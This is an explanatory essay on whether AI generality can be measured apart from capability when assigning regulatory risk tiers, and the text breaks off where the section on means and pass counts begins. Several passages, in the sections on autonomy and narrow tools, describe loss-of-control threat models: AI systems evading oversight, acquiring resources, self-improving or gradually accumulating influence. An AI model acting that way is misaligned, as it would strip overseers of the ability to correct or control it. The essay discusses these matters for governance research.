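# Can generality be measured separately from capability for AI risk tiers?

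## Capability, generality and risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of AI systems with its own duties or restrictions. Governments and AI companies mostly assign systems to tiers by capability, meaning the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, or by a proxy for it. A few rules and proposals also consider generality, meaning how widely a system's competence extends. A regulator or laboratory that already has a capability threshold (the measured value at which a system enters a tier) therefore has to decide whether to add a generality threshold. If it does, it has to define another quantity and defend it when a developer disputes the result.

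The case for adding generality to risk tiers starts from the intuition that a system able to do many things is more dangerous than a system that does only one, even if it does that one thing very well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws, treats two risks as inherent to advanced general-purpose systems and absent from narrow ones: loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down, and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The survey uses this assumption to decide which legal provisions to count, so the assumption needs evidence of its own. A threshold on capability alone may burden harmless narrow systems if the assumption is right, while a rule that requires generality could miss a dangerous narrow system if it is wrong.

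### What a capability threshold measures

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) suggests that risk tiers could classify advanced AI systems by expected harm, with specific mitigations attached to each tier. Setting the thresholds requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define their tiers in advance, which stops them from relaxing their standards as a release approaches. The tiers must also be measurable and based on model capabilities. Expected harm is the main concern, but nobody can observe it before release, so capability serves as a proxy. Arguing that generality should be measured as well implies that capability is an incomplete proxy.

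OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate three-tier scales for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. On the CBRN scale, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach Tier 3 by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Neither definition depends on how well the model writes software or persuades voters. These are thresholds on peak capability, which is a system's level in its strongest domain or in the one domain a tier covers. (A domain is a family of related tasks, such as biology or coding.) The loss-of-control scale also involves some breadth, because its top tier describes a model that outperforms leading experts on "diverse, open-ended, complex projects". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation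 organisation METR, lists capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, ranks forms of evidence about capability by fidelity and cost. The cheapest is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which a regulator can know before training starts. Compute's correlation with capability drifts as developers find more efficient algorithms, so the proposal would let compute set a minimum tier for a system but never a maximum. Next come benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They become less useful when their questions leak into training data or when the best systems all score near the maximum. The most faithful and most expensive evidence comes from tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or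 self-copying.

Training compute is also the least informative of these about generality, because the same amount could train a model that only predicts protein shapes or one that converses about anything. Benchmarks can be more informative if they cover several domains and evaluators report the scores separately. Averaging the scores loses much of that information. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives an example from a proposed test of general intelligence that weights ten domains at 10% each. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory storage gets nine points from the two domains, the same as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds argues that these failures are far from equivalent, because a system can still learn from experience if it is slow, but not if it retains nothing.

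### Three invented systems

The three invented systems below illustrate the problem. Their scores, also invented, run from 0 (no useful ability) to 5 (the level of a leading human expert).

| Invented system | Biology | Coding | Planning | Persuasion | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Small generalist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Broad advanced system | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

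Neither the mean nor the peak is enough on its own to tell all three systems apart. The specialist and the small generalist have the same mean, so a regulator who looks only at averages would treat an expert-level biology system and a mediocre all-purpose assistant as equals. Looking only at the strongest domain would equate the specialist with the broad advanced system, which has the same peak but can also write expert-level software and is nearly as good at planning and persuasion.

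Each has a rough real-world counterpart, and one published scheme has already put these counterparts into tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, scores one because it beats any human at its task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, also scores one because it was very general but inaccurate and poor at reasoning. OpenAI's o3, a new model when the proposal appeared, scores two, for generality and intelligence.

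The extra point changes a developer's obligations. In Tier 1, the developer faces safety audits before deployment but no requirements for training. In Tier 2, it must register with a national authority and submit an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. If generality were not counted, AlphaFold and o3 would land in the same tier, and GPT-3 would drop to Tier 0, which imposes no duties. The scheme does not fully separate generality from intelligence, though. The institute defines strong intelligence as expert-level performance on the tasks a system does best, but for a general model it adds "across a broad range of tasks", so breadth counts under two of the three headings.

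### Breadth, evenness and transfer

People who call a system general may mean any of three things, and a rule has to pick one before anyone can measure it.

Breadth is the number and variety of domains in which a system reaches a set level. This is close to the ordinary sense of generality and to the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) likewise describes generality as the number and types of domains in which a system performs well. A system's breadth depends on the level chosen. At level 2, the specialist covers one domain and the other two invented systems cover all four. At level 4, the specialist still covers one and the broad advanced system still covers four, but the small generalist covers none, which makes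 it less broad than the specialist. Breadth also depends on how the domains are divided. An evaluator who split biology into genetics, virology and biochemistry might credit the specialist with three domains instead of one, which is why the definition includes variety as well as number.

Evenness is how little a system's level varies between domains, whatever its average. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 1.7 for the specialist's four scores, 0.5 for the broad advanced system's and 0 for the small generalist's. By this measure, the small generalist is the most general of the three. A system that scored 0 on everything would be just as even, so a threshold on evenness alone would be a poor safeguard.

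Evenness also depends on how the evaluator groups the questions. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with invented scores for two agents that answer the same share (0.625) of 24 questions correctly. When the questions are grouped into six tasks of four, one agent scores similarly on every task (a variance of 0.016) and the other fails two tasks completely (0.203), so the first looks more general. When the same questions are sorted by subject and difficulty, the second looks more general. The first gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones, while the second handles easy questions consistently and does worse only as they become harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that generality should mean solving the whole range of tasks up to some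 level of difficulty. They also point out that comparing scores across tasks, as this example does, assumes that 0.75 on one task means the same as 0.75 on another, which is almost never true.

Transfer is how well a system does on kinds of task it was not trained or built for. The four scores in the table don't measure it. The broad advanced system might owe its results to flexible learning, or its developers might have trained it heavily on all four domains, in which case it could do badly on a fifth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make a related distinction between actual generality, which covers the skills a system already has, however it acquired them, and potential generality, which is its capacity to learn new ones. Their experiments cover only actual generality. The difference between breadth and transfer matters to regulators because breadth describes what a system can do on the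 day of the test, while transfer affects how well it does in uses that nobody thought to test.

Policy documents often define generality without separating these senses. The Future of Life Institute's definition combines breadth and transfer by requiring a wide scope of application, success at tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for, and significant ability to learn new tasks. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari video games without being given the rules, as strongly general alongside GPT-4. MuZero can count as general for the way it learns, but hardly for the range of things it can do, since it could not answer a question in English.

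An academic definition of generality can also mislead by measuring capability instead. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) first define generality as a model's expected performance across an environment of tasks. This is an average, so if tasks from the four domains are equally likely, the specialist and the small generalist both score 2. They later argue that two systems with equal means may not be equivalent, since one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They then adopt a measure of how success is spread over difficulty, which can distinguish between such systems.

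These senses all differ from a general factor, or *g*, which is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across a group of systems or people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that *g* is a feature of the population sample and does not measure how general any one agent is. A group that includes the specialist could have a strong general factor even though the specialist is good at only one thing.

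### Two tests for a generality threshold

Whichever sense of generality a regulator chooses, it has to pass two tests before it is used in a risk tier. The first is whether generality can vary while capability stays fixed, and in the invented example it can. The specialist and the small generalist have the same mean, but the specialist reaches level 2 in one domain and the small generalist in four. The broad advanced system also reaches level 2 in four domains, with the same peak as the specialist. However, the answer depends on what "capability" means. Across the three systems, breadth at level 2 has a correlation of +0.5 with the mean and −0.5 with the peak. Three systems are too few to draw conclusions about AI in general, but the change of sign comes entirely from the choice of capability measure.

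A regulator could also record both the mean and the peak, which together distinguish all three systems. With only four domains, though, fixing the mean and peak leaves almost no room for breadth to vary. If a system has whole-number scores, a mean of 2 and a peak of 5, its other three domains share three points, so it reaches level 2 in one or two domains in total. Over twenty domains, a system with the same mean and peak could reach level 2 in as few as five domains or as many as eighteen. Whether a breadth score adds information therefore depends partly on how many domains the evaluator tests.

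The answer depends even more on what real systems are like. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expected capability and generality to be neither independent nor directly correlated, partly because a system that specialises may have fewer computational resources left for other tasks. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, allowed for a trade-off between the two and asked which combinations would be safe, general systems with limited capability or less general ones with more. Large language models may offer fewer such combinations. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scored a set of them for the European Commission's research service and found that most had fairly balanced abilities. If every system is equally capable in every domain,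 its mean score already determines how many domains clear any given level.

The second test is whether knowing a system's generality improves predictions of danger beyond those based on capability scores alone. This improvement is generality's added predictive value. To estimate it, an evaluator would first predict a harmful outcome, such as success in a simulated cyberattack, from capability scores. They would then add the generality score and check whether predictions improve for systems not used to fit the prediction formula.

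The capability scores in that comparison have to include each system's peak score in the relevant domain, or differences in danger that come from the peak may be wrongly attributed to generality. If the danger of a biological attack depended only on skill in biology, the specialist and the broad advanced system would pose the same biological risk and belong in the same biological tier, despite their difference in breadth. If an attack also took planning and persuasion, the broad advanced system would be more dangerous, but an evaluator might predict this just as well from the separate planning and persuasion scores, without a generality score.

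It is an open question whether generality raises or lowers risk. Burden and Hernández-Orallo think that risk intuitively rises with generality, because safety guarantees take longer to construct for a system that is good at many tasks. But they also observe that a general system is easier to predict at a given level of difficulty, as with an assistant that people can trust to handle every easy request.

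A measure can pass the first test and fail the second. The length of a system's name, for example, varies freely at any level of capability but has no bearing on harm. A generality score that fails the first test can be worked out from the capability scores, so it adds very little to a prediction that already uses them.

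## How breadth could add to danger

A generality threshold only makes sense if breadth makes systems more dangerous, and it might for several separate reasons. Some harms require several skills at once, so a system that lacks one of them cannot cause the harm alone. A broad system can also cause harm in more ways, and its developer needs longer to establish that it is safe. People may also find it harder to control a system that can do most of what they do. A regulator can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and would need a different measurement for each.

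### Three formulas for risk

Suppose a system's risk depends only on its scores in biology, coding, planning and persuasion. If any one skill is enough to cause harm, the natural measure of risk is the system's highest score. If the harm requires all four, the lowest score is a better measure, because the weakest skill limits what the system can achieve. If each strong skill lets the system cause harm in a different way, the number of strong skills matters, and the table below counts those at level 4 or above.

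| Invented system | Highest score | Lowest score | Skills at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Small generalist | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Broad advanced system | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Generality makes no difference under the highest-score formula. The specialist and the broad advanced system both score 5, and they would still tie if the specialist's other three skills rose to expert level. Under the other two formulas, the broad advanced system scores higher, 4 to 1, entirely because of its skills outside biology.

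The lowest score and the count can also rank systems differently. The small generalist is riskier than the specialist by the lowest score (2 against 1) but less risky by the count (0 against 1). The count measures breadth at a set level. The lowest score is closer to a measure of evenness, since a single gap lowers it, although it also rises with a system's overall level. A regulator therefore needs to know how breadth would cause harm before choosing how to measure it.

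### Harms that need several skills

Safety engineers formalise this reasoning with fault tree analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the nuclear industry uses to work backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate in the tree passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one. A harm that requires biology, coding, planning and persuasion together sits above an AND gate.

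Some invented probabilities show how much an AND gate favours breadth. Suppose that a harmful project has one step for each of the four skills, and that a system completes a step 10% of the time if it is at level 1 in that skill, 30% at level 2, 80% at level 4 and 90% at level 5. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of the four probabilities, which is 0.09% for the specialist, 0.81% for the small generalist and 52% for the broad advanced system (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, for its scores of 5, 5, 4 and 4). The small generalist is nine times as likely to succeed as the specialist, although their mean scores are the same.

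Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume the steps are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. If a system tends to succeed or fail at all the steps together, its chance of completing the project can be as high as its chance at its weakest step, which is 10% for the specialist, 30% for the small generalist and 80% for the broad advanced system. The lowest-score formula corresponds to this extreme. The three systems rank in the same order with or without independence, but the broad advanced system's advantage over the specialist shrinks from 576-fold to eightfold.

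The formula should include only the skills that a particular harm requires. If a project requires biology and planning, a system's persuasion score is irrelevant. A generality score that covered everything would mix relevant results with irrelevant ones. An evaluator who knows which skills a harm requires can take the lowest result among them.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a "bottleneck analysis" that can be used to look for the skill limiting a system. An assessor imagines one ability at its maximum, holds everything else constant and asks what new risks would appear. If a system scores 1 in biology and 5, 4 and 4 in its other skills, raising biology to 5 would lift its lowest score from 1 to 4, so biology is the bottleneck. An assessor would find no such bottleneck in the specialist, because raising any one of its three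 weak skills leaves the other two at level 1. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to examine how abilities interact, which could catch cases like the specialist.

Combining skills is only one way AI could make attacks more dangerous. Jackson and colleagues draw on quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to list four: AI can make individual steps more likely to succeed, let attackers attempt more in the same time, lower the technical barriers for novices, and help coordinate the stages of an attack. Skill in one domain could be enough to improve a single step, and the number of attempts depends partly on speed and cost. Breadth seems most relevant to helping novices and coordinating stages. The relative importance of the four varies by attack scenario, and the models' estimates come partly from expert judgement, some of it simulated, so they are weak evidence about how much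 breadth matters in practice.

### More routes to harm

A broad system could also be more dangerous because it has more ways to do harm. Developers may add some of these unintentionally. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions, observes that current methods of building general-purpose systems tend to produce harmful capabilities along with beneficial ones. For instance, training a system to write better software may also make it better at attacking software.

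If each skill at level 4 or above opens a route with a 1% chance of leading to a serious incident in a year, the specialist's total risk is 1%. The broad advanced system has four routes, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. But if the same safeguard blocks all four routes, its failure will tend to open them together, so the extra three add little risk. In the extreme case, the total risk is no higher than that of the most dangerous route, and the highest-score formula applies again.

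The count also gives every route equal weight. A regulator might reasonably worry more about expert-level biology than about expert-level coding, planning and persuasion combined, in which case the specialist is nearly as dangerous as the broad advanced system. Weighting the domains by their danger would fix this, but the result would look much like the lists of capability thresholds, one for each dangerous domain, that companies such as OpenAI already have.

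Such a list can only include routes that somebody has thought of, which is a better argument for paying attention to breadth. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment works where engineers can specify the possible failures in advance, as they can for a reactor. General AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in new ways that are hard to list. Aguirre (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superhuman general-purpose AI. A chess program may play moves that nobody could predict, but it will only ever play chess, whereas the range of things a general system can do is itself unpredictable. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, whose training to predict text produced abilities that its developers neither predicted nor intended. On this argument, a count of known skills is useful mainly as a warning that the system probably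 has others, and a test of transfer to unfamiliar tasks might give a more direct warning.

Breadth could also affect how far harm spreads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that specialised agents can cause significant problems in their own domains but are unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas general agents may carry risks from one sector to another. Yet they set the level of risk by "efficacy", meaning how much an agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is, rather than by generality. On their scales from 0 to 5, a Waymo self-driving car, which can physically injure people, scores 4 for efficacy and 2 for generality, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools scores 3 for both. They use generality to help decide whether rules should apply to one sector or to many, which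 is a separate decision from assigning a risk tier.

### Predictability and safety guarantees

To show that a system is safe, a developer has to consider the situations in which people will use it. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, distinguish "menu" systems, which have a fixed repertoire of tasks, from general systems, which do not. A developer can at least test every task on a menu, even a long one. The number of tasks still matters because skills can interact. Four skills form six pairs and ten skills form 45, so testing every pair takes over seven times as much work with ten skills as with four.

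When a system has no fixed list of uses, developers may simplify the problem of assessing it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn about this in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To keep the argument manageable, assessors may assume a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system, and so leave out some risks. In their own method, Wisakanto and colleagues make a different compromise by covering a wide range of hazards in less depth, because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

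This argument supports stricter testing for general systems more clearly than it supports the claim that they are more harmful, because a system can be safe even if its developer cannot yet prove it. The argument also depends more on whether a system's range of tasks is open-ended than on how many tasks it covers. A translation service that covers 200 languages and does nothing else may be easier to assess than an assistant that does only a few things well but will attempt anything.

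Burden and Hernández-Orallo share the concern about safety guarantees, but they also argue that generality can make a system more predictable. They treat generality, capability and control as separate quantities and illustrate them with a toy world, in which an agent must reach a goal on a grid within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits that trap the agent for the rest of the episode. The difficulty of a layout is 1 minus the probability that a randomly moving agent reaches the goal. An agent's capability is the area under the curve of its success rate plotted against difficulty, and its generality is how steeply that curve falls.

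Generality in this sense means handling every task up to some level of difficulty. Burden and Hernández-Orallo contrast an agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby with one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was usually there in training. They call the first agent general but not very capable. Its operator can predict its failures from the difficulty of the task and avoid giving it hard ones. The second agent will fail at some very easy layouts, and an operator can't predict those failures from difficulty alone.

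At a fixed level of capability, an agent with more of this kind of generality does better on easy tasks but must do worse on hard ones, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that the hard tasks may be more dangerous. The effect on risk depends on the harm in question. An automated pilot is a hazard if it cannot handle a difficult landing, whereas an attacker has less use for a system that cannot carry out a difficult attack.

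We can learn little about attackers from the toy world, because its only risk is falling into a pit. That risk resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a malfunction, as opposed to misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to cause harm. An agent can't fall into a pit and reach the goal in the same episode, so an agent that always reached the goal would have no risk. But a real system that always succeeded at whatever its user asked could be extremely dangerous.

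Burden and Hernández-Orallo report no experiments on how generality affects risk. Their one formal argument concerns control, which they define as how little an agent's path varies. They calculate it as the maximum possible entropy (a measure of unpredictability) minus the entropy of the squares the agent visits. They claim that more control means less risk, because an agent that keeps to a successful path is less likely to wander into a pit. However, they average control only over layouts where the agent's chance of success exceeds a set level. If that level is 90%, the chance of falling into a pit on those layouts is already below 10%. Most of an unreliable agent's risk comes from the layouts the average leaves out, so the argument does not establish that more control lowers the agent's total risk.

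### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger to human control is concentrated where three properties are all high: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He observes that only humans currently combine all three, and that an AI system that did could replace people instead of assisting them. The institute's tier proposal uses the same three properties.

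Each property might matter for control because a system that lacks it needs people. A narrow system needs people to do the rest of the job, a system without autonomy needs people to direct it, and an incompetent one needs people to correct its mistakes. These people can also notice when something goes wrong. An organisation that handed an entire operation to a system with all three properties might have nobody left who could notice.

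Aguirre's further arguments about losing control rely less on breadth. He expects superhuman AI to have every incentive to improve itself, and he asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. Both points concern systems that far exceed human ability, so neither necessarily applies to a system just because it is as broad as a competent office worker. Aguirre thinks society has absorbed general-purpose AI of roughly average human ability fairly smoothly.

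Showing that generality contributes separately to danger would require comparing systems that are equally autonomous and intelligent but differ in breadth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which adopts Aguirre's three properties, provides only the narrow system in such a comparison, a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would have high autonomy and intelligence, but the document rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because its generality is low.

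The example does not isolate generality, though. Driving does not help a system evade supervision, and that may explain the car's safety more than its narrowness does. An equally narrow and autonomous system that could only break into computers would be much more worrying. The Singapore document itself recommends continuous monitoring of systems with advanced cyber-offence skills, since they could power agents that operate online without human help.

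The same document lists the abilities a system could use to undermine human control: autonomous action and planning, evading oversight, persuasion, acquiring money and computing resources, cyberattacks, and AI research. A system with all of these would be fairly broad, but it could still be very poor at medicine, law or music. If loss of control requires several of these abilities together, the relevant measure is the lowest score among the required abilities, and evaluators can test each one individually.

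Breadth across all human work may matter more if people lose control gradually. The Singapore document describes AI systems accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single moment of escape. A system that is useful in every sector could gain influence in every sector, even if it never tried to evade oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect generality with the replacement of human labour, though only as a hypothesis.

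### Narrow tools and skilled users

The main objection to a generality threshold is that a narrow tool can be dangerous by itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, cites an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and classified some as potentially dangerous. Of the potentially dangerous tools, 61.5% were fully open-source, so their developers have little control over who uses them. A rule that covered only general systems could miss all of these tools, although the classification is based on what they might enable, not on recorded harm.

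The user of a narrow tool can supply some of the skills that a harmful project requires. A simple way to model this is to take the higher of the user's and the system's scores for each skill, then apply the lowest-score formula to the results. The table below does this for a novice who scores 1 in every skill and for a skilled user who scores 3 in biology and 4 in coding, planning and persuasion.

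| System in use | Novice | Skilled user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Specialist | 1 | 4 |
| Small generalist | 2 | 3 |
| Broad advanced system | 4 | 4 |

The specialist system is as useful to the skilled user as the broad advanced system, since biology was the only skill that needed improvement, but it makes no difference for the novice. Defenders of a generality threshold can therefore reply that breadth changes who can cause harm, even where it doesn't change the worst harm possible.

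*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) made a version of this argument about real technologies. It starts from a situation in which few people can cause large-scale biological harm. Specialised biological design tools raise the ceiling on what those people could do. Language models make existing knowledge easier to access, which may lower the barriers for everyone else. Together, the two kinds of system could let more people reach the higher ceiling.

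The reply is convincing if tiers are meant to reflect expected harm, which depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how bad it would be. If 1,000 experts could carry out an attack and a broad system enabled a million novices to do it too, the number of potential attackers would rise about a thousandfold. The risk would rise by less if novices were less likely to try or more likely to be caught. Breadth may also help people who already have money and some expertise. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, points out that a wealthy person with bad intentions could already try to hire a team of chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. An AI system that supplied the team's skills and obeyed its user would remove that obstacle.

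However, the reply is weak if a tier is meant to reflect the worst harm a system could enable. OpenAI's CBRN scale gives more weight to severity in this way, since it ranks help for experts in creating new threats above help for novices in creating known ones. Experts can supply the skills the system lacks, so breadth matters least for the higher tier.

Even where access by novices is the main concern, what the Singapore document calls uplift studies may be a better measure than a generality score. These studies compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. A study with novices would directly measure how far the system makes up for the skills they lack, which evaluators could only infer from a generality score.

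An uplift study can also account for combinations of systems. Suppose a novice has access to the specialist and to an assistant that scores 1 in biology and 4 in everything else. With either one alone, the novice's lowest score is 1, but with both it is 4. Such combinations are realistic. In 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* already described language models that operate other scientific tools and laboratory robots. Aguirre recommends building general systems out of narrower components, because people can monitor the components more easily. A regulator who scored the assistant and the specialist separately would find that neither was both broad and expert in biology, and would miss what a novice could do with the pair.

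## Scoring a system's breadth across abilities

A regulator can measure a system's breadth directly by listing abilities, testing the system on each and combining the results. The tests must use a common scale, and combining the results requires a rule for how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The simplest published scales omit most of these steps and rely on an expert to put each system in a category.

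### Categories of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise one such scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, which rates generality and performance separately. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to a level above every human. On this scale, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is narrow but performs at the 99th percentile, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only emerging.

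The scale has only two categories of generality, so it cannot rank one general system as broader than another. A general system also has to reach the required percentile on most tasks, and somebody has to decide which tasks to include. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think generality comes in degrees, so they propose a scale with five levels above zero. The table paraphrases their scale and gives their ratings of four systems.

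| Level | What the agent can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain | |
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of similar tasks, such as board games | Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognition | |
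| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | |

An expert could apply this scale in minutes, but two experts might disagree. To separate G.3 from G.4, they would have to count the domains of human cognition, which the scale doesn't list. It also doesn't define what level of performance counts as "mastery" or as operating "successfully". The small generalist, which scores 2 out of 5 in everything, is at least G.3 if level 2 counts as success, but otherwise has no clear place on the scale. These ambiguities matter little when discussing broad types of AI, but a developer whose legal duties depended on the difference between G.3 and G.4 would dispute the result.

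### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

An evaluator who wants to score breadth with numbers instead of categories needs scores that are comparable across abilities. The percentage of correct answers is a poor basis for comparison because benchmarks differ in difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates tasks and systems on the same scales.

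The scales come from 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without demanding more ability. Each rubric describes demand levels, meaning how much of an ability a task requires, from 0 to "5+", with three example tasks per level. Every task gets a level on each scale. In a well-known psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

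Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, the correlation between its ratings and the consensus of five people ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

To score a system on one ability, an evaluator runs the system on the questions and sorts them by how much of that ability they demand. At each level, the evaluator discards any question that makes a higher demand on another scale, since the system might fail it for an unrelated reason. The evaluator then plots the success rate against the demand level and fits an S-shaped curve. The system's score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remained after filtering, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3. It should answer about half of the questions correctly at that level, more at level 3 and fewer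 at level 5.

A score of this kind depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, its percentage would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. The score also does not depend on which other systems the evaluator tests.

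The demand levels also help predict which questions a system will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make these predictions. They then measured how often it rated a question the system got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one the system got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. Averaged over 15 language models, with more weight on the accurate ones, the figure was 84% for familiar kinds of question, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scales capture part of what makes questions hard, though the study predicted success on test questions, not harm.

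The scores are less reliable for abilities that benchmarks rarely test. The ADeLe Team's published curve for verbal expression is based on about 290 questions, compared with almost 2,000 for attention and search. The scores are also less reliable at the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of very hard questions, and the strongest models they tested still succeeded fairly often at level 5. For these models, the curve crosses 50% beyond the hardest questions in the set, so the ability score is an extrapolation.

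Measuring breadth also assumes that level 4 in one ability is as impressive as level 4 in another. At present, this rests on the judgement of the people who wrote the rubrics. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scales against human success rates, so that one person in 10 could do a level-1 task, one in 100 a level-2 task and one in 1,000 a level-3 task. A few dozen people per question would be enough for the low levels, but level 5 would require testing around 100,000 people to expect a single success. Burden and colleagues propose extrapolating from the easier levels instead, or recruiting experts to confirm that somebody can do the hardest tasks. The choice of people also matters, because testing science graduates would make scientific reasoning look easier than testing the general public would.

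Calibration could also change what a threshold means. On the proposed human scale, half of people can do a task at level 0.3, and only one in 10,000 can do a task at level 4. Burden and colleagues mention a human-normed score of 50% as a possible threshold, but they illustrate their framework with thresholds of around 4 on the uncalibrated scale. If "50%" means being able to do what half of people can do, these are very different standards, and a regulator would have to say which one applied.

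### A framework for the EU

Burden and colleagues wrote their framework in 2025 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to turn the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model into a test. They start from 14 abilities that earlier researchers had drawn from psychology and adapted to AI. These include planning, memory, navigation, communication, social interaction, and the processing of images and sound. To reduce the burden on developers, they keep only four:

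- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They regard these as a minimum for a general-purpose model and accept that "a different selection may be defensible". Many of the tasks people expect of such a model do not require an ability such as physical movement.

In this protocol, the evaluator first specifies exactly what they will test, including any tools. A calculator or web search can let a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail, so every model should have the same tools. The evaluator then excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The remaining models take the ADeLe tests without human help, in whichever medium suits them best, such as text or speech. Finally, the evaluator scores each model's ability in the four domains and combines the scores into one result.

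The exclusion step removes the clearest cases of narrowness before any scoring. AlphaFold, for example, would presumably be excluded because it cannot follow instructions for other tasks. Scoring then only has to sort models that already accept a wide range of requests. All 15 models in the framework's illustration are language models, so the illustration offers no evidence about how a truly specialized system would score.

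The four domains also limit how well the score can measure danger, because they leave out planning and social interaction, which an attack might require. This omission would be a defect if the score were used to set risk tiers, though it isn't one in a test of whether a model is general-purpose.

### Means and pass counts

An evaluator using the framework can either average the scores and compare the average with a threshold, or count how many domains reach a threshold.

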